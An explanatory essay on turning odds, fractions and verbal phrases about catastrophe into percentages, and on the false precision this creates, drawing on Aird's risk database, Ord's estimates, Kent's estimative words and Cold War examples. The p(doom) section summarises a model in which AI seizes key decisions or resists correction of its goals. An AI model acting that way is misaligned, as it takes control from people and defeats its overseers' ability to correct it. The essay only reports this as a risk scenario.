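# Turning words and odds about catastrophe into percentages

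## What is converted, and the arithmetic of conversion

Some people give the chance of a catastrophe as "1 in 1,000", others as "no better than fifty-fifty" or "5%", and many say only that it is unlikely. Anyone comparing these estimates must first put them into a common form, usually a percentage. Michael Aird (2020) did this in a public database of existential risk estimates, a spreadsheet connected with his work for the research group Convergence Analysis. He explains at the top of the sheet that he converted every estimate into a percentage and added the original in brackets if it was in another form. One cell reads "~17% (~1 in 6)" and another "~0.1% (~1 in 1000)". Aird followed the same rule in the May 2023 version.

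A likelihood statement is anything a person says or writes about how likely an event is, in words, odds or numbers. The estimator is the person or group whose judgement it expresses. Conversion means restating a likelihood statement in another form, nearly always as a percentage.

Most of the events in Aird's database are existential catastrophes. In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Aird quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is the risk of such an event, and writers often confuse the two. Aird's example is a paper on pandemics by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, which gives certain outbreaks a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". That converts to 0.01%. Read literally, the figure is the chance of a chance, but they presumably meant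 the chance of the catastrophe itself.

Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so the worry is about premature extinction, and that replacement by equally intelligent and sentient successors need not count as a loss. She also lists disasters that would be similarly bad with people still alive, such as a nuclear war that leaves the survivors at subsistence level for good, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Anyone who counts premature extinction as an existential catastrophe should therefore give existential catastrophe at least as high a probability as premature extinction, and perhaps a much higher one.

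P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence leads to an existential catastrophe, but there is no agreement on which event counts as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the usual meanings. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner take the typical meaning to be human extinction within the 21st century, although their own formula for doom later in the paper also covers permanent disempowerment. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), complains that the term may also refer to death by AI within ten years or two hundred, or to what happens if somebody builds artificial general intelligence.

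### Why people convert

Comparison is the plainest reason. Ord's "1 in 30" for engineered pandemics and the 2% median from a 2008 conference survey are awkward to compare until the first becomes about 3%. (They still aren't estimates of quite the same thing: Ord's concerns existential catastrophe by 2120 and the survey's concerns extinction by 2100.)

Estimates must also be put in a common form before they can be averaged. In one copy of the May 2020 sheet, someone, probably not Aird, added columns that restate the estimates of total risk as a chance per century and average them. The eight estimates included have a mean of 18.2% and a median of about 17.6%. Three others produce a spreadsheet error and are left out because the sheet gives no period for them.

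Some calculations use the probability only as an input. The expected value of a choice, for example, is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. People often use expected value to argue for spending on catastrophe prevention, since even a tiny reduction in the probability of a large enough loss may be worth a great deal. A word like "unlikely" has to be converted into a number, such as 2%, before it can be used in this calculation.

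Growiec and Prettner offer a worked case of putting probabilities together. They split P(doom) into four parts. The first, p₁, is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. The second, p₂, is the probability that it takes over the main decisions, given that it arrives. The third, p₃, is the probability that its goals then conflict with human flourishing. The last, p₄, is the probability that an AI whose goals were good at first resists correction when they later need changing. Doom comes by either of the last two routes:

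p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With every part at 0.5, the first route contributes 0.125 and the second 0.0625, for a total of 0.1875, which they round to 19%. They say that the inputs are their own illustrations and that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for the four values separately. The equation shows why an economist wants numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers any better founded.

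The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose researchers compiled many of the estimates that Aird later collected, advises against combining estimates without carefully considering how they might interact. The advice appears in *Key concepts*, a guide to the centre's database.

### The forms and their formulas

No formula converts a verbal probability phrase, such as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility", into a percentage. The person converting it has to decide, or find out, what range of probabilities the phrase covers. Numerical forms are easier to convert.

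A percentage is a probability multiplied by 100. Estimators of very small risks often write decimals or powers of ten, and mistakes can happen when moving the decimal point two places to convert them. Aird correctly converts 0.0000019 to 0.00019%. In the May 2020 copy, one cell in a column of percentages contains "0.05" with no per cent sign. Read as a decimal, that is 5%, but if the sign was left out, it is 0.05%, which is a hundred times smaller.

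A one-in-X statement gives the probability as a fraction with numerator one. The formula for "1 in X" is

p = 1/X

so "1 in 10" is 10% and "1 in 1,000" is 0.1%.

Odds compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it does not. "a to b against" means that for every b chances of the event there are a chances of its absence. All the chances together number a + b, which gives

p = b/(a + b)

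"3 to 1 against" is therefore 1/4, or 25%. For odds of "a to b on", or "in favour", the formula becomes a/(a + b), so "3 to 1 on" is 75%. If someone says only "3 to 1", the reader has to tell from context whether the odds are for or against. "Fifty-fifty" means odds of 50 to 50, which is 50/(50 + 50), or 50%.

In ordinary speech people use "odds" and "chances" interchangeably, and a sentence like "the odds are one in ten" is common. The preposition is a better guide than the noun. "In" signals a share of all the chances, "to" signals a ratio between the two sides. The two are easy to mix up because the same pair of numbers appears in both, and how much the mix-up matters depends on X. "X to 1 against" is 1/(X + 1), whereas "1 in X" is 1/X:

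| X | "1 in X" | "X to 1 against" | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 14.3% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0999% | 0.0001 |

A probability of one in X is always larger than odds of 1 to X, by a proportion of 1/X. It is a half larger at X = 2, a tenth larger at X = 10, and a thousandth larger at X = 1,000. Confusing the two is harmless for most estimates of extinction from natural causes, since nobody knows those risks to within a thousandth of their value. For P(doom), where many published figures lie between 10% and 50%, it can change an estimate by more than rounding would.

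Betting odds need one more step because a bookmaker's odds are prices that include a profit margin, so the probabilities the formula gives add up to more than 100%. For example, prices of 4 to 6, evens and 4 to 1 on the three horses in a race convert to 60%, 50% and 20%, a total of 130%. Odds that a person states as an opinion don't include this margin.

Some statements are about the event not happening, usually about survival. The conversion subtracts the stated probability from 100%, so a 70% chance of avoiding extinction becomes a 30% chance of extinction. It also turns upper limits into lower limits and vice versa, so "at most 70%" for survival becomes "at least 30%" for extinction.

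Converting a range means converting each end separately. Luke Oman, asked about the chance that a particular nuclear winter would kill everyone, put it "in the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000". Aird gives this as 0.001–0.01%, with the ends in reverse order because a larger denominator means a smaller probability. If someone wants a single figure, the midpoint depends on which numbers are averaged. Halfway between the two percentages is 0.0055%, or about 1 in 18,000. Halfway between the two denominators is 1 in 55,000, or about 0.0018%, which is about a third as large. Aird leaves the range as it is. The added columns in the May 2020 copy give a different range, "0.3-0.4%", as 0.35%, but its ends are close enough that the choice of midpoint makes little difference.

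Even when the formula is fixed, the compiler decides how far to round. Aird rounds one in thirty (3.333…%) to "~3%" and one in 14,000 (0.00714…%) to 0.007%. Another compiler could have kept more digits without making an arithmetic error.

### What a likelihood statement asserts

The formulas deal only with the value, which is the position on the scale from 0 to 100%. An estimator usually also conveys how precisely they mean the value, whether it is a limit (such as "at least" or "no more than"), the event, the period in which it would happen, and any condition the estimate assumes. They also convey how committed they are to the estimate, which can range from a considered judgement to a number made up for the sake of argument.

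A sentence by the philosopher John Leslie contains nearly all of these. In 1996 he wrote that the probability of the human race avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". Aird's database records this as a risk of extinction over the next five centuries of "At or above 30%". The subtraction is right, and Aird has kept the event and the period. He has also read "as high as" as setting an upper limit on the chance of survival, which makes 30% a lower limit on the risk of extinction. That seems the natural reading, though Leslie may have meant 70% as a hopeful best guess. "Perhaps" appears only in a note at the end of the row, where Aird quotes the sentence. The added columns give the estimate as 30%, and then as 6.89% per century. These figures no longer show that the estimate was a lower limit or that Leslie was tentative, and the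 second has two decimal places although his own figure was a round number.

Leslie states no condition, but other estimators do, and the condition can matter more than anything else in the statement. Aird records several estimates by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI systems working against humans. One is about 5%, with no condition, and another is about 70% if AI capabilities jump suddenly instead of growing step by step. If a list printed both as Shah's P(doom) without the condition, he would seem to contradict himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that a useful probability of doom would be conditional on which actions people take.

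A source can leave the event or the period unclear, and the percentage alone does not show this. The compiler then has to guess or leave the question open. One estimate of the damage from nuclear war gives a period of 200 years, but Aird suspects that the author may have meant 100. Aird also could not tell whether "not surviving AI", in an estimate by Stuart Armstrong, meant only extinction.

An author's commitment to an estimate is probably the easiest part to lose, because it is usually stated in a neighbouring sentence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that one kind of failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and said of the figure, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." James Fodor put existential risk from unaligned AI over a hundred years at 0.05%, but asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously, since he gave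 them largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Aird quotes both caveats in his notes, but someone who copies only the column of percentages loses them, and 0.05% then looks like a more careful measurement than 10%.

Ord's own total has undergone most of these changes. Growiec and Prettner report that he puts the probability of human extinction by 2100 at "about one in six (16.7%)". The conversion is correct, but the entry in Aird's database covers existential catastrophe of every kind and runs to 2120. Ord's request that readers take his numbers as orders of magnitude appears beside it.

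## One in six, one in a thousand: odds and false precision

Ord's figures, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), are his personal estimates of the chance that various things will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The caption of his table, quoted in Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), repeats his warning about orders of magnitude and adds that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The table below lists most of Ord's estimates, with the exact conversion and the range his caption allows.

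| Cause | Ord's estimate | Converted | Within a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes together | 1 in 6 | 16.7% | 5.6% to 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 1.1% to 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 1.1% to 10% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 0.67% to 6% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.033% to 0.3% |
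| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.033% to 0.3% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.033% to 0.3% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0033% to 0.03% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0033% to 0.03% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000033% to 0.0003% |

"Other human-made risks" include permanent dystopias, nanotechnology and extreme scientific experiments. "Other environmental damage" covers such things as overpopulation and the loss of biodiversity.

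Every percentage in the third column is a correct conversion, but someone who saw only that column would probably think Ord knew more than he claimed.

### How wide is "1 in 6"?

One sixth is 16.666…%, and a compiler might print it as 17%, 16.7% or 16.67%. Readers usually assume that a writer has rounded to the last digit shown, so "17%" covers anything from 16.5% to 17.5%. The original fraction is a rounded number too. If Ord picked the nearest whole number for X, then X could have been anything from 5.5 to 6.5. Since 1/6.5 is 15.4% and 1/5.5 is 18.2%, "1 in 6" covers a wider range than any of the three percentages:

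| What the reader sees | Range it covers | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in 6", with Ord's factor of three | 5.6% to 50% | 44.4 |
| "1 in 6" | 15.4% to 18.2% | 2.8 |
| "17%" | 16.5% to 17.5% | 1 |
| "16.7%" | 16.65% to 16.75% | 0.1 |
| "16.67%" | 16.665% to 16.675% | 0.01 |

The range for "one in six" is 280 times as wide as the range for "16.67%", and the range Ord gave is more than 4,000 times as wide.

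In the May 2020 copy of Aird's database, Aird entered Ord's total as "~17% (~1 in 6)", but the added columns give it as "17.00%" per century and "0.19%" per year. Two decimal places imply a value between 16.995% and 17.005%, which excludes one sixth (16.67%). A constant yearly risk that adds up to 17% over a century is 0.186%, which rounds to 0.19%, but starting from one sixth gives 0.182%, which rounds to 0.18%. The last digit of the annual figure therefore comes from rounding 16.67% up to 17%, not from Ord's views.

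A range around a probability is harder to interpret when the probability is one person's degree of belief. A reader who commented on Aird's post took Ord to mean that new information could well persuade him to triple an estimate or cut it to a third, but probably not to go further. The reader suggested that the factor of three comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Halfway between two neighbouring powers, measured by ratio, is a factor of √10, or about 3.16, so an estimate further out than that would have been rounded to a different power.

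This rule works for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but less well for 1 in 30, which would have become 1 in 10. Ord evidently meant to rank engineered pandemics below unaligned AI, but his two estimates differ by a factor of three, and by his own account either could easily be off by that much.

For large risks, it also matters whether the factor multiplies the probability or the odds. Tripling a probability of one sixth gives 50%. One sixth is also odds of 5 to 1 against, and tripling the odds in favour gives 5 to 3 against, or 37.5%. The caption doesn't make clear which is meant, though tripling the probability is the plainer reading. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the two methods give almost the same result.

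Aird was surprised that Ord claimed even this much precision. He suspected that it may be appropriate to remain uncertain about the order of magnitude, even after years of research. He allowed that the evidence is better for some risks, particularly asteroid impacts, and that when an estimate is already high, the actual risk can't be many times higher. A risk estimated at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower, but not a hundred times higher.

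The estimates in his database fit this view fairly well. For asteroids, Ord's 0.0001% is close to the 0.00013% that Pamlin and Armstrong gave in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. For nuclear war they gave 0.005%, a twentieth of Ord's estimate. For synthetic biology they gave 0.0001%, while Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 33,000 times as high. The categories don't match exactly, and disagreement between people is not the same as one person's uncertainty. But when estimates differ by a factor of thousands, it matters little in practice whether a list shows 3%, 3.3% or 3.33%.

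### Adding up the separate risks

Ord's table offers a way to test how much precision his estimates can bear, since the separate risks should roughly produce the total. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. For the eight human-made and pandemic risks in the table this is

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999 ≈ 0.822

which leaves a 17.8% chance of at least one catastrophe. The two natural risks are too small to change that figure.

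Ord's total of 1 in 6 is 16.7%, which differs from 17.8% by more than one percentage point if both numbers are exact. But 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, so the parts agree with the total only at the precision Ord used.

Independence is an assumption as well. If only one existential catastrophe can ever happen, and each estimate is the chance that a given cause brings it about, the estimates should be added. Their sum is 19.0%, or 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5. At the other extreme, if the smaller risks arose only in futures where AI also causes a catastrophe, the total would be no more than the 10% for AI. Ord's 1 in 6 lies between these limits, and the choice of assumption changes the total much more than rounding does.

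Errors in the individual estimates matter even more. If the risks are independent, dividing the AI estimate alone by three lowers the total from 17.8% to 11.8%, and tripling it raises the total to 36.1%. Tripling the nuclear war estimate instead raises the total only from 17.8% to 18.0%. If all eight estimates were three times too high, the total would be 6.2%, and if all were three times too low, it would be 47.2%. The decimal place in 17.8% therefore depends on the AI estimate being right to within a small fraction of its value.

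### Why a round number stops being round

People who say that a trip took fifty minutes usually mean about fifty. If it took forty-nine, the sentence is strictly false, but nobody would object. Linguists call this latitude pragmatic slack, and "forty-nine minutes" has much less of it. *Context, precision, and social perception*, a study of how listeners judge speakers who use such numbers, attributes the difference to granularity, or how fine a scale the speaker is using. Someone who says "fifty" may be choosing among multiples of ten or five, while someone who says "forty-nine" must be counting single minutes.

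Whether a number is round depends on the scale, so changing the scale can change how precise the number seems. A distance of 60 miles converts to 96.56 kilometres, and a traveller who read the second figure would think somebody had measured the road. Similarly, one half, one quarter, one fifth and one tenth still look round as percentages (50%, 25%, 20% and 10%), but one third, one sixth and one seventh become 33.3%, 16.7% and 14.3%, which look like measurements.

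Ord's table puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Converted to percentages, these become 10% and 3.33%. He applied the same caveat to both, but in a column of percentages the pandemic estimate looks more careful, only because 100 is divisible by 10 and not by 30.

The range of 15.4% to 18.2% worked out above for "1 in 6" also depends on the scale, because it assumes that Ord considered every whole number as a possible X. People don't do this for larger values. Hardly anyone would say "1 in 31", so the alternatives to "1 in 30" are probably 1 in 20 and 1 in 40, or perhaps 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. If Ord was choosing among multiples of ten, "1 in 30" covers 1 in 35 to 1 in 25, or 2.9% to 4%. If he was thinking in coarser steps, it covers more. Readers can guess at the steps much more easily from "1 in 30" than from 3.33%.

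Who is speaking also affects how exactly people interpret a number. *Imprecise personae* describes an experiment in which people chose the picture that matched a description such as a price of $200. They interpreted the number more exactly if the speaker seemed nerdy, a type that listeners associate with precise speech, than if the speaker seemed laid-back. The experiment was not about probabilities, but people may well take "one in six" more literally from a researcher's spreadsheet than from the same researcher in conversation.

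### Digits as a sign of confidence

Two experiments by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer suggest that readers don't ignore extra digits. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some rounded, such as 21 miles, and others precise, such as 20.85 miles. The volunteers judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident.

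The second experiment tested whether this affects whose advice people take. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 participants were paid to guess prices in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some precise ($63), and chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given precise numbers.

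It's reasonable to treat extra digits as a sign of confidence. Welsh, Navarro and Begg studied estimates made under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. The number of figures also held information that people's own confidence ratings did not. So a reader who sees 16.67% and infers a confident estimator is following a rule that often works, because estimators normally choose their own digits. But when someone has converted "one in six" to 16.67%, the digits come from a calculator and the rule gives the wrong answer.

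The effect has a limit. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, a paper on how forecasters express uncertainty, notes that people may take precision as a cue for expertise unless they think the precision is unwarranted. Some readers would surely find it absurd to give a risk of human extinction to two decimal places. Others may not realise that such a figure, unlike a distance or a price, can't be checked. None of the published experiments described here tested this on estimates of existential risk, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

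### Equal chances that don't seem equal

Converting odds to a percentage can change how large a risk seems, even when it adds no spurious digits. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review by Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less likely or less risky than "1 in 20 people". They also perceive "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200", perhaps because ten cases are easier to picture than one. If these findings carry over to catastrophes, turning Ord's "1 in 6" into "17%" makes the danger seem somewhat smaller, although the probability has hardly changed.

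The findings are mixed, so it would be rash to say that a particular format always raises or lowers perceived risk. Some experiments on medical risks have found a "1-in-X effect", in which people judge "1 in 20" to be a larger chance than "10 in 200". Later studies have tended to find a smaller effect than the first ones.

One-in-X odds can also be misread when they appear in a list. A larger X means a smaller chance, but Schneider and colleagues warn that readers may go by the size of the denominator and rank 1 in 700 above 1 in 500. Readers could make the same mistake with Ord's full table, where the denominators run from 6 to one billion (for a risk not listed above). Converting the odds to percentages helps here, because readers can easily see that 10% is more than 3%.

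Percentages have less of an advantage for very small risks. Schneider and colleagues suggest that frequencies may be more useful below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Readers can easily miscount the zeros in 0.0001%. A common denominator avoids both problems. On Ord's estimates, out of a million equally likely futures, an AI catastrophe would happen in 100,000, a catastrophic nuclear war in 1,000 and a catastrophic impact in one. But a catastrophic engineered pandemic would happen in 33,333, which brings back the false precision.

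Schneider and colleagues recommend giving the same number in more than one format, such as a percentage and a count out of 100. This limits how much any single format influences the reader.

### Kennedy's odds of war

Giving a range at least shows how rough an estimate is. The best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1969) reports that President Kennedy put the probability of disaster "between 1 out of 3 and even". Allison's source is *Kennedy* (1965), by the president's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. It was published after Kennedy's death, so the estimate rests on Sorensen's report of what Kennedy said.

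Kennedy's range converts to 33% to 50%. The decimal in "33.3% to 50%" would make him seem surer of the lower limit than the upper, whereas "somewhere", which comes before "between" in fuller versions of the quotation, suggests that he was sure of neither. Anyone who needs a single number again has two options, because averaging the percentages gives 41.7% and averaging the denominators gives 1 in 2.5, or 40%. Kennedy gave neither figure, and 41.7% looks far more exact than anything he is supposed to have said.

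The numbers have changed less in retelling than the rest of the statement. In the 1969 article the event is "disaster", in a passage about the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. *At 50, the Cuban Missile Crisis as Guide* (Allison, 2012) makes it escalation to war, and a recollection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) makes it "nuclear war". Listing the chance of nuclear war as 33–50% would assume that Kennedy expected any war with the Soviets to become nuclear, which he may well have done. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes nearly the same range to historians looking back, rather than to Kennedy. A reader who came across both versions might count them as two independent estimates that agree.

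Other members of Kennedy's administration saw the danger very differently, according to statements collected by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2022). McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, estimated the risk at "one in 100". C. Douglas Dillon, who sat on the committee that advised Kennedy during the crisis, said that its members had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had feared for his life. Kennedy's upper limit is only one and a half times his lower limit, but his lower limit is 33 times Bundy's estimate. Kennedy's range describes his own uncertainty and is a very poor guide to how unsure a historian should be.

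Estimates this rough can still be useful. Hellman argues in a chapter on nuclear risk that it may be enough to know the failure rate of deterrence to within one or two orders of magnitude. If the rate were 1% per year and stayed constant, a child born today would have a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime. If it were 1 in 100,000,000 per year, the risk would be acceptable. These rates differ by six orders of magnitude, so an error of one or two would not turn one conclusion into the other.

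### One in a million

Hellman compares the lower rate, 1 in 100,000,000 per year, to the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. Over a century that is about one in a million, the same as Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets. Here "one in a million" is an actual estimate for a specific event over a specific period, so 0.0001% is a fair conversion.

In conversation, "one in a million" seldom means a probability of 0.0001%. People often use large round numbers for emphasis, as in "I've told you a thousand times". The phrase can mean only that the speaker thinks something is very unlikely and doesn't want to discuss it further. If someone dismisses the danger of nuclear war as "a one-in-a-million chance", a compiler who enters 0.0001% records a probability a thousand times lower than Ord's, though the speaker may never have had a probability in mind and might well accept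 1 in 10,000 if asked.

The compiler has to judge from context whether the phrase is meant literally. A stated period or a calculation suggests a literal estimate. So does a list that gives other risks as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, because it shows that the estimator was distinguishing between small probabilities. Without any of these, the phrase is closer to "extremely unlikely" than to a number, and the compiler needs to treat it like a verbal probability phrase.

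### Would a tilde solve the problem?

Compilers can already mark a number as approximate. Aird puts a tilde in front of many of his percentages, and he could also have used fewer significant figures. Writing "~17%" might seem to address every concern about false precision raised so far.

The tilde helps, since few people would read "~17%" as 17.00%, but it doesn't show how approximate the number is. In "~17% (~1 in 6)" it covers both the rounding of 16.67% to 17%, which is a third of a percentage point, and Ord's factor of three, which amounts to tens of points. A reader could reasonably take "~17%" to mean 15% to 19%. People also tend to drop tildes when they want to calculate with the numbers, as happened in the added columns in Aird's database.

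A number marked as approximate conveys something different from the bare number. *Context, precision, and social perception* compared how listeners judged speakers who said "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" and plain "fifty minutes". The exact and explicitly approximate forms led to different impressions of the speaker, while the effect of the plain round number was more flexible. An estimator who wrote "1 in 6" with no qualification left the reader to decide how loosely to take it. A compiler who adds a tilde may be right to do so, but is making that decision on the estimator's behalf.

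Rounding to significant figures works badly for fractions like these. With one significant figure, 1 in 6 (16.7%) becomes 20% and 1 in 7 (14.3%) becomes 10%, so the first is now double the second, and 1 in 7 is the same as 1 in 10. With two significant figures they become 17% and 14%, which are close to the original values but again suggest that the estimator was thinking in single percentage points. Even one significant figure is too precise for Ord's estimate, because "20%" covers only 15% to 25%.

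Rounding can also mislead readers. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Confidence confusion* considers someone whose best estimate is 31.5% but who isn't very sure of it. Writing "31.5%" suggests too much confidence, while rounding to "30%" misstates the estimate. For technical readers, the contributor suggests stating the margin, as in "31.5% ± 2.5%".

That kind of margin suits an error that is equally large in both directions. Ord's uncertainty is uneven in percentage points, because a factor of three lowers 16.7% by 11 points but raises it by 33. The full range of "about 6% to 50%" is more faithful to his estimate, but printed alone it leaves out his best guess, and a reader who takes the midpoint will get 28%, or about 1 in 4.

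## What percentage does "unlikely" stand for?

Ord and Kennedy gave numbers, but someone who says only that a catastrophe is "unlikely" leaves the reader to choose a percentage. Even people who agree on the word may have different percentages in mind. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes how he discovered this at the CIA.

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate saying that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the same question of his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest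 answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

Those odds convert to 20% and 80%. A compiler could enter 65%, which was Kent's own view, or 50%, the middle of the range. Neither would be the board's estimate, because its members had agreed on a phrase but not on a probability.

"Unlikely" does better than "serious possibility". A survey in CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* gives the odds that intelligence analysts and policy staff most often attached to various phrases, and the share of each group whose answers agreed to within ten percentage points:

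| Phrase | Most frequent answer, analysts | Most frequent answer, policy staff | Agreement within 10 points, analysts | Agreement within 10 points, policy staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some slight chance" | 10% | 10% | 77% | 79% |
| "Unlikely" | 20% | 20% | 80% | 79% |
| "Seems unlikely" | 20% | not given | 68% | not given |
| "Possibly" | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| "Serious possibility" | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |
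| "Good chance" | 70% | 70% | 81% | 81% |

If a compiler had to choose one number for "unlikely", 20% would be defensible, at least for analysts. About four in five of them meant something between 10% and 30%, but a reader can't tell from the word alone whether a particular writer did. Adding "seems" left the most frequent answer at 20% but lowered the analysts' agreement from 80% to 68%.

### Kent's table of words and percentages

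After the Yugoslav episode, Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. On the second attempt they started with the numbers and allowed only five steps between certainty and impossibility. The last column below shows the calculated ranges.

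| Kent's phrase | Kent's figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2% to 12% |

The ranges leave gaps between them. No phrase covers a 15% chance. None covers a 1% chance either, because the only category below 2% is impossibility.

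Kent gives two figures for "unlikely" on the same page. He lists it as a synonym of "probably not", which makes it about 30%, but in a note to readers beside his table he says it means odds of about three to one against, or 25%. He also writes in the note that when analysts are "almost certain" something will not happen, there is still a chance of 5% or less that it will, while his table puts that chance at around 7%. These differences are small, and Kent would probably have said they were well within his margins.

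Kent deliberately left "possible" out of the five steps. Analysts were to use it only when they could say no more than that something was neither certain nor impossible, and they were never to put an adjective in front of it. A compiler who follows this rule can't convert "possible" to a percentage, because the writer used it to say that no odds were available. Kent admitted that ordinary speakers also use the word for a low probability, anywhere below 40, 30 or 20 per cent. Later research supports his caution. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz collected numerical interpretations of probability words in 1990, and according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, the middle half of the answers for "possible" could span as much as 43 percentage points.

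Hedges such as "we believe" raise a further problem, since a compiler has to decide whether they change the probability. Kent treats "we believe" as a synonym of "probable" when it stands alone, so it is worth 75%. If "we believe it likely" multiplied the two, the result would be

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

or about 56%, although the writer almost certainly meant 75%. Kent's ruling was that "likely" carries the odds in such a sentence and the verb in front of it adds nothing. This seems right for "we believe that extinction is unlikely" as well. The verb softens the tone, and a compiler who shaded the number to reflect it would be counting modesty as probability.

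Kent never got his colleagues to adopt the table. Some laughed at it, and others, whom he called the poets, thought he was giving language a bogus precision. Other parts of the intelligence services had their own scales. Photo-interpreters defined "possible" as Kent defined "probable", and "probable" as he defined "almost certain". A reader who looked up the photo-interpreters' "probable" in Kent's table would have got about 75% instead of about 93%. The table gave no figure for "possible".

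### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Early in 1961 Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as favourable. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he and his colleagues had expected readers to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good".

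People who want forecasters to use numbers like to tell this story, but the evidence for the 30% is weaker than the evidence for the phrase. The memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to McNamara in February 1961 contains the phrase but not the percentage. For the percentage, Friedman and colleagues cite a book that Peter Wyden published in 1979, 18 years after the invasion failed. Gray may have remembered the figure correctly, but by then he also had reason to remember himself as a doubter.

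The memorandum also makes Kennedy's reading look less careless than the story suggests. Just before the famous phrase, the chiefs give a "favorable" assessment of the chance of initial military success. They then say timely execution of the plan has "a fair chance of ultimate success", which they say depends on a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. In an annex, they use "a fair chance" for the narrower goal of holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. A president who read "fair" in this context could reasonably have thought it meant "fairly good".

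The chiefs were also assessing a different plan, a landing near the city of Trinidad. In March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs because Kennedy wanted a quieter site, according to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a teaching case for Harvard's Kennedy School (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998). The chiefs still preferred Trinidad. A list of historical estimates that gave "Bay of Pigs invasion, 30%" would attach the number to a plan the chiefs had not seen when they made their estimate.

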